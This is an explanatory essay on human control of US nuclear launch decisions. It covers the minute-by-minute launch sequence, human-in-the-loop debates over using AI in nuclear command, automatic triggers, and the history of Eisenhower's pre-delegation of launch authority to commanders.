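# Human Control of Military Launch Decisions: Automatic Triggers, Pre-Delegated Authority and Allied Command Networks

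## How a launch decision is made and where a person can be taken out of it

Command and control is the military term for the people, rules, sensors and communications through which a state directs its forces. The part that warns of nuclear attack and carries nuclear orders is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American version is the best documented. It serves a single decision-maker, the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Council wrote that rule down in 1948. The rule rests largely on policy tradition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*.

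A warning of incoming missiles strains this system more than anything else. A missile from the other side of the planet reaches US territory in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine stationed much closer takes about 15. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) gives these figures and adds that in some situations the president may get a 30-second briefing and then six minutes or less to decide. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman, the US land-based missile, and later a persistent critic of the launch procedures. If the president waits during a real attack, the US may lose the missiles in their silos or the means of sending any order at all. But firing on a false warning would start a nuclear war, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that nobody can call the order back.

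### The steps and their times

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes, minute by minute, the American launch sequence in response to an attack by Russian land-based missiles. A person acts at nearly every step, and in each case one can name a system that could replace that person, even if nobody has built it.

| Step | Minutes after Russian launch | Who acts | What could take that person's place |
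|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | Nobody: satellites send the data automatically | Already a machine |
| Assessment | By 4 | Warning crews rate their confidence in the threat | Software that issues the rating |
| Conference and briefing | 4–10 | Officers alert the president and advisers; a commander presents options | Software that ranks the options, or a rule that skips the call |
| Decision | 10–17 | The president | An order given earlier, an automatic trigger, or advice that the president merely confirms |
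| Authentication | 17–17.5 | The president proves his or her identity to the Pentagon | Codes already in a commander's hands |
| Transmission | 18–20 | Pentagon staff compose and send the order | A machine that sends a stored order |
| Execution | 20–27 | Launch crews check the order and fire | A remote or automatic launch signal |

The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30, so the last American silo missiles launch with almost no time to spare. American submarines begin firing only between minutes 35 and 40, after the attack has landed. Submarines at sea can wait months for an order, so the purpose of launching quickly is to protect the silo missiles and the command system.

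Most of the public figures for this sequence come from Blair. The Congressional Research Service (2018) was quoting him when it reported that Minuteman missiles fire within two minutes of an immediate order and submarines within 15. His own estimates vary a little, from five minutes after the president's order to launch up to 400 silo missiles in the 2018 article to about ten in the 2019 timeline. Older documents by other people give some support. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, hold the conference, send the order and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. A 1975 RAND study estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a decision. Both documents are in a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive (2019).

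The timeline covers only land-based missiles. A submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight would arrive before minute 17, when the president in Blair's account gives the order. Unless the whole sequence were shortened, the order would come after the first explosions or not at all.

### What the people in the sequence do

Satellites pick up the heat of a rising missile within about a minute. By minute four, crews at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, and at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat. Early-warning software already does much of the sorting. It applies fixed rules to identify a launch and its path, then passes the result to human operators for validation, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner,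 2025).

The main technical check against a false alarm is that two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, must agree. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) explain this rule in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, and add that human analysts also weigh the international situation before they believe the data. But in Blair's timeline, the ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, so half of the check arrives after the president has heard the briefing and begun the deliberation it should inform.

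The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and the likely deaths, and recommends a course of action. Other advisers join if they can reach a telephone in time, which they have sometimes failed to do in exercises and real incidents. None of them has a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the president does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress to order a launch, and neither can overrule the order. The president would usually choose a prepared plan from the satchel that a military aide carries, but can ask for a new one if there is time.

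The president reads out a code from a card to prove his or her identity. The Pentagon's war room then sends a message shorter than a tweet, containing the plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and a further code that crews compare with one in their safe. If the two match, the crews take the order to be the president's. But Blair notes that the war room and its backup centres hold every code in the message, so a match shows which office sent the order but not who made the decision. A commander at one of those centres could send an order that crews could not distinguish from the president's. A false order can also be sent by mistake. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

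Designers deliberately made the weapons themselves harder to use. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists the two-person rule, under which two operators must independently confirm and act, and the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a weapon unusable until the code arrives. These measures stop a rogue crew but not a properly formatted order based on a mistake.

Accounts differ on how strongly this procedure pushes the president towards a launch. Chambers and colleagues deny that it leads there automatically. They write that many conferences end without the president ever joining, and that even when a large attack is on the way, a launch is possible but not the default. Blair describes a script that everyone expects to end in retaliation, and calls the pressure on the president "jamming". He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, on a system built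 "to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The accounts differ partly because Chambers and colleagues describe what the procedure permits, while Blair describes what people rehearse. Chambers and colleagues also report that the conference scripts had recently become "less interrogative" and that training now dwelt less on the all-out attack, which suggests that Blair was right about earlier practice.

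Jamming also matters because it is an old and entirely human form of the third substitute in the decision step, advice so complete that the president only confirms it. It requires no computer, though software that drafts the assessment and ranks the options could take it further. An order given earlier and an automatic trigger both remove the president openly, but when the president only confirms advice, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the decision involved any judgement.

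### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about machines and weapons use three terms for these arrangements. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person has authorised that particular action. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* cites the US Defense Department's 2012 wording, "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene.

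The Pentagon's categories are similar. Its 2023 directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override and which roughly match "on the loop". Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, roughly match "in the loop", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive within 90 days.

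Having a person in the loop differs from having one on the loop in what happens when the person does nothing. With plenty of time, this hardly matters, since an attentive operator gets the same result either way, but the less time there is, the more often the person will do nothing. Suppose missiles will hit a warship in twenty seconds and the officer on watch needs thirty to make sense of the screen. If the officer is in the loop, the ship's guns don't fire and the missiles hit, whereas if the officer is on the loop, the guns fire, even if the "missiles" are an airliner. The Department of Defense has allowed supervised autonomous weapons for this job, the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

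If a president in the officer's place were undecided or out of contact at minute 17, a system with a human in the loop would not launch the missiles, but one with a human on the loop would launch them unless somebody stopped it.

US policy does not require a human in the loop for conventional weapons. Horowitz (2025), who was in charge of the policy at the Pentagon, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials may suggest otherwise. For nuclear weapons, the United States does promise a human in the loop, covering every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", and it repeated the promise in May 2026. The reference to the president matters because "human in the loop" alone does not specify which human, and a general with authority to fire would satisfy it.

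### Always and never

Positive control ensures that forces use their weapons when they receive a proper order, and negative control ensures that they do not use them otherwise. Hays calls the pair the "always/never rule". Satisfying both is difficult because measures that make weapons more certain to work when ordered tend to make wrongful use easier, and vice versa. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. A coded lock, for example, stops a thief or a mutinous crew from using a weapon, but it also stops a loyal crew if everyone who knows the code has died.

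Safety and effectiveness tend to conflict, but there are exceptions. Chambers and colleagues observe that the United States has often improved both together. Submarines that an enemy cannot find are the obvious example, since they make retaliation more certain and remove a reason to launch quickly. The hard choices are those that remain after a state has made what improvements it can to both.

The requirement that weapons always launch when properly ordered is hard to meet because of the threat of decapitation, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. If a few people and some antennas are lost, the surviving weapons may never receive an order. Chambers and colleagues consider a cruise missile or hypersonic glider aimed at the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines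 off the American coast would probably go undetected until they hit their targets, in which case the launch decision sequence would never begin. American law names a line of successors to the president, but a successor still has to learn of the attack and reach the forces.

One answer is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before its weapons land. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way during the Cold War, but Hays uses that phrase for waiting until the first detonations and "ride out" for waiting until the strike is over. Firing early saves the silo missiles and gets the order out while the command system still works, but it means acting on sensor data alone. American officials have disagreed about that tradeoff for decades. In records the National Security Archive published, Harold Brown, later defense secretary, argued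 in 1970 that the option would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive" to Moscow. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, thought it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. William Odom, on the White House staff in 1979, wanted to remove the option from the war plan because the warning systems were not good enough and the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". President Reagan kept the option in a directive but told planners not to depend on it irrevocably, so that Moscow could never be sure whether the United States would use it.

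The dispute over launch on warning continues. Blair wanted to abolish it along with the silo missiles. Chambers and colleagues would keep the ability to fire promptly, because giving it up would remove an option in extreme circumstances and let adversaries know it was gone. They add that even a president with a mistaken attack assessment would seldom have good reason to respond with a massive missile strike.

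### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some hold that a person with the proper authority must decide on every launch at the time, based on the facts of that attack. If there is too little time to decide, they would rather make the forces able to wait than remove the person, and they accept some risk that retaliation never comes.

Others would pre-delegate, giving subordinate commanders authority to use weapons in stated circumstances so that an attacker gains little by killing the president. A human still decides, but it is a commander acting on instructions the president wrote before knowing what would happen. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan pre-delegated authority extensively.

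A third school would use an automatic trigger, which lets a machine start the response when set conditions are met. People make their decision when they choose the conditions and switch the system on. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the usual example.

The last position is to join several countries' command systems so that allies can share warning data, pass orders to one another and act together. Hays points to the NATO members whose aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, and to regional missile defences, as forces that already need such coordination. Time is short here too. In 1958, when Britain asked for an agreed procedure for joint decisions, Robert Fearey, a State Department official, estimated that "there might be time" to consult with only a radar warning, but none once bombs were falling. Linking allied systems determines who shares the warning and the orders but not who or what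 decides, so a government can combine it with any of the other three positions.

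## The case for a human decision before every launch

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that nearly everyone who writes about AI and nuclear war wants a person to make the final decision to fire. They agree less about why. Some of their reasons require only a person who can say no, while others require a person with independent information and time to use it.

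Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, makes one of the broadest cases for a human decision before every launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) says he thinks machines cannot replicate human reasoning, grasp of context, common sense, emotional awareness or moral judgment. Machines now reason well enough that his claim about reasoning looks doubtful. But his case does not depend on people making fewer mistakes, since he also calls humans "highly fallible" and expects AI to overtake them at more and more security tasks.

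### What a person can add

A person can know things that no warning sensor measures, for instance that the other government is in peace talks or that a colleague is running a drill. In 1979 American warning computers presented a training tape as a Soviet attack. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI cannot fix this kind of error, because recognising the tape takes knowledge from outside the command system. A president who sees only what the warning system displays also lacks that knowledge, and Lin asks what "in the loop" would mean for a president informed "only by screens driven by GPT".

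Crises are also rare, so a model has little crisis data to learn from. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) treats the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a main obstacle to using AI safely for nuclear decisions. Officers on watch have also spent their careers in peacetime, but they may have a general sense of how governments behave, like the one that helped the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judge a missile warning false in 1983. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits his instinct more than any protocol, but concedes that nobody knows what an AI system would have concluded in his place.

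People can also wait, ask another question or refuse. How much this helps depends on where they sit in the chain. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that American forces train extensively to carry out a presidential order, and that he is confident they would. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official at the National Security Council, says that nuclear states no longer rely on one person declining to turn a key. If both are right, the refusals that matter have to come before the order, from warning officers, advisers or the president. Even these people may not use that freedom. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on difficult questions in which access to AI advice nearly ended participants' willingness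 to suspend judgment, although the advice was wrong.

The argument from responsibility is that courts, voters and superiors can hold a person to account but cannot punish a machine. General Anthony Cotton, speaking to the Senate as head of US Strategic Command in March 2025, promised that AI would stay subordinate to the "authority and accountability vested in humans". Accountability matters for a single mistaken strike or a near miss, but after a full nuclear exchange there might be no court or electorate left. A president with six minutes to decide is also unlikely to be thinking about either. An automatic trigger does not remove responsibility entirely, but it spreads it over many people and years, which makes it harder to assign to anyone.

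A person can also decide that retaliation would achieve nothing. Suppose a mutinous Russian submarine crew destroys an American base with one missile, and the Russian government immediately calls to disown the crew and offer help finding the submarine. A trigger that checks only for a nuclear explosion on American soil would still launch a retaliatory strike. Vaddi calls nuclear use "inherently a political decision", which depends on how the enemy's population will react and what will happen at home, as well as on which targets are destroyed. If cold analysis were enough, he says, the United States could have fed its war plan to a computer long ago.

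This is the strongest reason, because better sensors do not weaken it. Even a flawless detector would establish only that an attack had happened. Advocates of automatic triggers, however, consider the freedom to hesitate a defect, because an enemy may hope for that hesitation.

Defenders of human decision-making also claim that people are harder to exploit than a fixed rule. An enemy who learns the rule can fake the conditions that trigger a launch, or plan an attack that stays just short of them, but cannot be sure what a president will do. The claim is stronger for prediction than for deception. Shanahan expects adversaries to use forged video of leaders and tailored disinformation to corrupt the judgment of senior officials, whereas a forged speech would not affect a trigger that uses only radar and seismic data. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants a human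 in the loop to guard against corrupted data, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He did not explain how that person would notice corruption that the software had missed, which would probably require a separate source to check against.

### Any human, or an informed one

McGuire would keep the decision with the president even under very bad conditions. He concedes that this means "a very stressful few minutes", but thinks removing the president would add a lot of risk for little benefit. Vaddi says leaders in every nuclear state have badly wanted to avoid using these weapons, which is a reason why even a rushed and confused person might be worth keeping in the decision. On this view, the human is useful mainly because they are reluctant to launch, and being reluctant takes little information or time.

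But the procedure may work against that reluctance. Blair thought it pushed presidents towards launching. The psychologist Paul Slovic has a similar worry about how the options are presented to them. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, which he wrote with Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, discusses a scene in the film *A House of Dynamite* in which a president has minutes to choose from a card of options that assume retaliation. A reluctant leader may not think to ask for the option of waiting if it isn't listed.

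Those who want an informed human to make launch decisions therefore ask for more than a human presence. Lin points out that a promise to keep someone in the loop does not ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago in July 2025 as the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) and called for longer decision times as well as human control. Lin suggests that states might gain some of that time by banning anti-satellite weapons, submarine-launched missiles fired on low, fast trajectories, and weapons that strike the ground from space. He thinks such limits might also reduce the pressure to use AI, since much of its appeal is speed.

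### When the person is the danger

People panic, misread evidence and cling to first impressions. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) calls bias a critical and neglected factor in these decisions. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* names overconfidence and three other biases. The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating what a plan will cost and how long it will take. The illusion of validity is unwarranted faith in a judgment because the evidence forms a coherent story. Under the prominence effect, people let the most easily defended goal, such as national security, crowd out others they value, such as protecting foreign lives. The article argues that authoritarian leaders have more freedom to act on these biases.

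The host of the ChinaTalk discussion put the objection more bluntly, saying he would choose a driverless taxi over an average human driver every time. He expects that within a decade AI will do most intelligence and targeting work better than a sleep-deprived 25-year-old. Vaddi said the host was probably right about the analysis, but not about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Sole authority makes the objection much stronger. It lets an American president order a nuclear strike when no attack is under way, and requiring the president's decision gives no protection against a president who wants to launch one. A trigger that responded only to nuclear explosions could still fire by mistake, but it would not start a war out of anger or vanity.

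The usual reply is that a state can add a second person to a human decision. The laureates' declaration, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, calls on every nuclear state to adopt a "two-person rule" for any decision to use nuclear force. Missile crews already work this way, and the rule would extend the practice to the top of the chain of command. An automated launch leaves no decision at the time of the attack for a second person to join. Engineers could require two programs to agree, and a committee could approve the trigger's conditions in advance, but nobody would judge the attack itself.

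Requiring a second person to approve a launch has drawbacks, though. Someone has to reach that person within the few minutes available, an enemy can kill either of the two, and both may be relying on the same false information. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, suggested a narrower reform in an interview with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). He proposed limiting the president's authority when a decision is not urgent, and at least requiring consultation with the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council. This addresses the objection well because a reckless leader is most dangerous when starting a nuclear war, and there is usually time to consult before doing so. When warning systems report incoming missiles, the drawbacks of requiring a second approval are greater, and a false warning is more of a worry than a reckless leader.

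### The last step or the whole chain

Supporters of a human decision disagree most about what happens before it. Cotton wanted AI in much of that work. In October 2024 he said that Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools", and that AI must never make the decisions itself. A month later he gave the example of a president asking for a new plan, and said he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than a couple of hours. Neuman wants AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to bring large benefits for early warning and detection.

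Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposes using AI to forecast how an enemy will react. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he imagines a model that estimates China's response to a conventional American strike on a naval base on Hainan island. His hypothetical output lists a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input, and humans would choose the targets and the course of action. Peters writes that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts enemy behaviour better than people do.

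It would be very hard to find out whether it does, because Peters himself describes nuclear crises as largely unprecedented, so there are few past cases to check the 10% or the 2% against. Lin separates questions of fact from questions of intent for this reason, and doubts that AI will add much confidence about intent. Peters would also let the model calculate which nuclear option is most likely to end the war and which is most likely to bring full-scale retaliation. That is close to a recommendation, and a commander with only minutes to decide might treat it as one.

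Shanahan thinks a human at the last step is not enough. He considers the danger of a machine with launch authority well understood and fairly easy to prohibit, and worries more about errors that begin far from the nuclear system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary intelligence and conventional systems feed into them. A routine assessment containing a language model's mistake could pass through several offices, lose the label marking it as AI-generated, and reach a president who does not know AI was involved. Scharre and Depp (2026) give this some support in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They report that nuclear AI is a lower priority at the Pentagon than AI for intelligence analysis and planning, which is moving ahead, including in the recent operations in Iran.

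Something like Shanahan's scenario happened during that war. In spring 2026 an intelligence report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials called off the operation after they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Keating adds that military aircraft were already in the air. The story relies on four anonymous sources, and it is unclear how anyone discovered the error. People did catch the error, which gives Cotton's side some support. But people had also passed the report on until the aircraft took off, and they had far longer than a president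 would have during a missile attack.

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies say in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that promises of human control by themselves offer "little more than an illusion of safety". They would set a ceiling on the probability of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million per year, and test each combination of people and machines against it, much as American regulators do with reactor accidents. The method multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warning software reports a non-existent attack once in ten years, backup systems miss one such error in 100, operators miss one in 100 of the rest, and the president acts on one in ten of those that get through. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in a million, which is ten times the ceiling. If the operators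 come to trust the software and miss one error in ten, the risk rises to 1 in 100,000, even though humans are still in the loop at two points.

Saltini and Pan admit that such methods are weak at estimating human and organisational failures, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. Their proposal is also hard to reconcile with the views of others who want a human decision before every launch. Taken strictly, a numerical ceiling would permit a fully automatic system that stayed below it, because the number measures the risk of accidents and leaves out responsibility and the purpose of retaliation.

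In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, a 2026 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin warn that current AI could magnify leaders' mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Requiring a human at the final step does not solve this problem, because the AI would impair that person's judgment. Lin does not oppose all uses of AI in nuclear command. His 2025 talk divided nuclear command into five functions and asked six questions about each, including whether a person has time to review the output and whether anyone can check it against the facts. Routine force management passed all six. The launch decision failed five and received a qualified yes on the other, which asked whether comparable commercial uses exist.

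| | Would allow | Would require | Would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | AI in intelligence processing, tracking of forces and preparation of options | A human decision | AI making the decision |
| Peters | AI forecasts of enemy reactions, including to nuclear strikes | Commanders who treat the forecast as one input | AI choosing targets or courses of action |
| Shanahan | AI in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research | Study of every system that feeds nuclear decisions, and disclosure of generative AI in assessments behind nuclear options | AI authorising or carrying out a launch, and other uses if studies show the combined risk is too high |
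| Saltini and Pan | Any arrangement below the agreed risk ceiling | A numerical estimate of accident risk | Any arrangement above the ceiling |
| Lin | Low-stakes uses such as predicting maintenance needs | A separate judgment for each function | A narrow set of uses, such as giving a chatbot the launch codes |

Neuman would have AI route orders, but Lin judges that this function has high stakes, no time for human review and no good way to limit the damage from a failure. Lin also expects only a marginal gain from sending orders faster.

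Vaddi and Lin also disagree about warning. Vaddi hopes that faster detection could give a president a few more minutes. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, also sees room for AI to improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. Lin answers that physics limits warning, because ground radars cannot detect a missile until it rises over the horizon, and software cannot change that. AI might shorten the work before and after that moment. The saving of hours that Cotton describes would matter most in a slow crisis, when a president has time to ask for a new plan.

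Some who insist that the president decide apply this only to the first use of nuclear weapons. McGuire says that once the weapons are flying "all bets are off". He assumes that leaders would have delegated decisions by then, and that AI might be making some of them, possibly including decisions to use more nuclear weapons. Vaddi notes that Congress has gone further, with language on positive human actions in carrying out nuclear orders. He thinks this language may cover a theatre commander to whom the president had delegated a decision.

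## The case for giving commanders launch authority in advance

The theatre commander in Vaddi's example has real predecessors. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower secretly told a few senior officers when they could use nuclear weapons without asking him first, and the next two presidents kept the arrangement.

The case for giving commanders launch authority in advance starts with the threat of decapitation, an attack that kills the president before any order goes out. Such an attack may leave hundreds of bombers intact but useless. If a general in Nebraska, an admiral in Virginia and another general in Europe can also order a launch, killing the president no longer prevents retaliation, and the enemy loses the main reason to try it. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American long-range bomber force, argued in 1950 that senior officers had to be able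 to act if a Soviet surprise attack destroyed Washington.

*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 study by Feaver and Geers, includes LeMay's argument and compares pre-delegation with other ways of surviving decapitation. Presidential succession is slow, and the vice president, the speaker of the House and the cabinet might die together or be out of reach. Few of them would know the war plans. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential Succession and the Authority to Release Nuclear Weapons* describes the worst case, in which the president and all seventeen successors are dead or incapacitated and nobody knows who could order a response. Command could instead pass automatically to the defense secretary and then down through the generals, but Feaver and Geers doubt that civilians would agree to this or that the Supreme Court would allow it. It could also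 produce several "presidents" at once if communications kept failing and coming back. A pre-delegation instruction kept in a safe is "essentially free", while communications that could survive every attack would cost too much.

Pre-delegation also keeps the order legal, since the commander carries out the president's own instructions. According to *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, the president may delegate this power down the chain of command "virtually without limitation". Pre-delegation also spares the president from choosing between commanding the forces until an attack reaches Washington and trying to escape. A 1978 Pentagon advisory study, quoted by Feaver and Geers, concluded that a president there could do one or the other, "but not both".

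### Twelve commanders

Invented numbers make the benefit and the risk easier to compare. Suppose twelve commanders each have an independent 50% chance of surviving an attack. The chance that all twelve die is 0.5^12, or 1 in 4,096, so the chance that at least one survives is about 99.98%. Suppose each also has an independent 0.1% chance per year of using the authority wrongly, whether through error, false information or disobedience. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999^12, or about 1.2%.

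| Commanders with authority | Chance that at least one survives an attack | Yearly chance of wrongful use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few commanders. Going from six to twelve adds about 1.5 percentage points to the chance that at least one survives, but doubles the risk of wrongful use. That risk is present every year, whereas having a survivor matters only if an attack comes. Over thirty years of peace, the 1.2% annual risk accumulates to about 30%.

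Both calculations assume independence, meaning that one commander's death or mistake makes another's no more likely. An enemy who knew who held the authority would aim at all twelve headquarters in one salvo. If the commanders all live or all die together, the chance of a survivor falls back to 50%. If a false report fools either all twelve or none, the yearly risk of wrongful use drops to 0.1%, but twelve commanders then fire instead of one. The 0.1% is also an average over quiet years and dangerous ones. In a crisis with the telephone lines down, each commander's risk might be 5%, and the risk that at least one of the twelve fires wrongly would be 46%.

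Requiring any two of the twelve commanders to agree would lower the yearly risk of wrongful use to below 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, and at least two would survive 99.7% of the time. But the two would have to reach each other after an attack that had already cut off the president, and pre-delegation exists because communications might not survive.

Feaver and Geers consider human nature the weak point of pre-delegation. A coded lock cannot hold back a commander whose authority is meant for when nobody can send the code. That commander must hold everything needed for a valid order, and so could make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command. LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground, although nothing in the declassified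 parts of Eisenhower's instructions allowed that.

### What Eisenhower approved

Eisenhower first granted advance authority for air defence. The antiaircraft weapons of the 1950s often missed fast, high-flying bombers, but a nuclear warhead would destroy a plane even with a near miss. In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament of American air defence, along with "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the panel calculated that firing all these weapons would release about as much explosive energy as a single strategic bomb. Eisenhower signed the air-defence authorization in April 1956.

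On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower signed a broader authorization, which added attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. According to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a September 1958 analysis by the National Security Council's executive secretary, it would take effect only when the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. He was still revising the text in May 1960.

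The Joint Chiefs of Staff turned these instructions into a separate order for each command around December 1959. SAC's order survives, with large deletions, as the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. In it, "Authorizing Commanders" are the heads of certain major commands whom the president had empowered to "expend" nuclear weapons. They included the commanders of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Feaver and Geers count up to seven such commanders between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The 1957 authorization allowed the authority to pass as low as the commander of a numbered army, fleet or air force. But the National Security Archive reports that in December 1958 Eisenhower insisted that it not pass to an officer such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval.

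Authorizing Commanders could act only when the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President" or a successor. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a February 1957 draft that had let a commander act when "in the judgment of the operational commander" there was no time. The later wording dropped the reference to the commander's judgment and added "clearly". The same officer would still have had to judge the situation, but under the new wording he had reason to keep calling Washington if the case was doubtful.

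Commanders also could not answer "minor" incidents with nuclear weapons. The attack had to fall on "major" American forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2001). A conventional attack could qualify. If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany and the commander had been unable to get a decision from Washington in time, he could have used nuclear weapons first.

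How hard the commander had to try to reach the president depended on where the weapons would explode. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, set out the rules in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). By then Johnson had approved an updated version of these rules, which he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

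| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
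| Nuclear attack that has struck the US | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort that did not endanger the command itself | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union |

Bundy traced the looser rules for defence to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was "a very much less serious matter" when they would hit only military forces. Feaver and Geers also find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons. An antiaircraft missile is useful for only a few minutes, and if a commander fires one by mistake, it explodes mostly over American or Canadian territory rather than the Soviet Union.

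The drafters expected that commanders would rarely need delegated authority to retaliate. SAC's order assumes that the president would know roughly as much about an attack as the Pentagon did, and would therefore order the response himself unless immediate communication was impossible. It also refers to a nuclear attack that has "in fact occurred", confirmed through procedures the president had approved. This standard was stricter than launch on warning, because a radar report of incoming bombers would not have been enough.

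The Atlantic commander's order is less reassuring. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, he had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them all to find out whether an attack had happened. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible. That inference is reasonable if every channel goes dead at once, but a widespread enough technical failure would look the same from a ship. The order did require him to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

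Each Authorizing Commander also had to make sure that he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The published text does not include a method for doing this, though one may be in the pages that are still secret. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could communicate with the president or a successor. Feaver and Geers accept this in principle but think that taking control back would be difficult during a fast-moving crisis.

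### Eisenhower's doubts and Dulles's fears

Eisenhower was uneasy about signing instructions that delegated nuclear weapons use to commanders in advance. At a meeting in June 1958, he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that the need for a quick response might require more delegation (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*).

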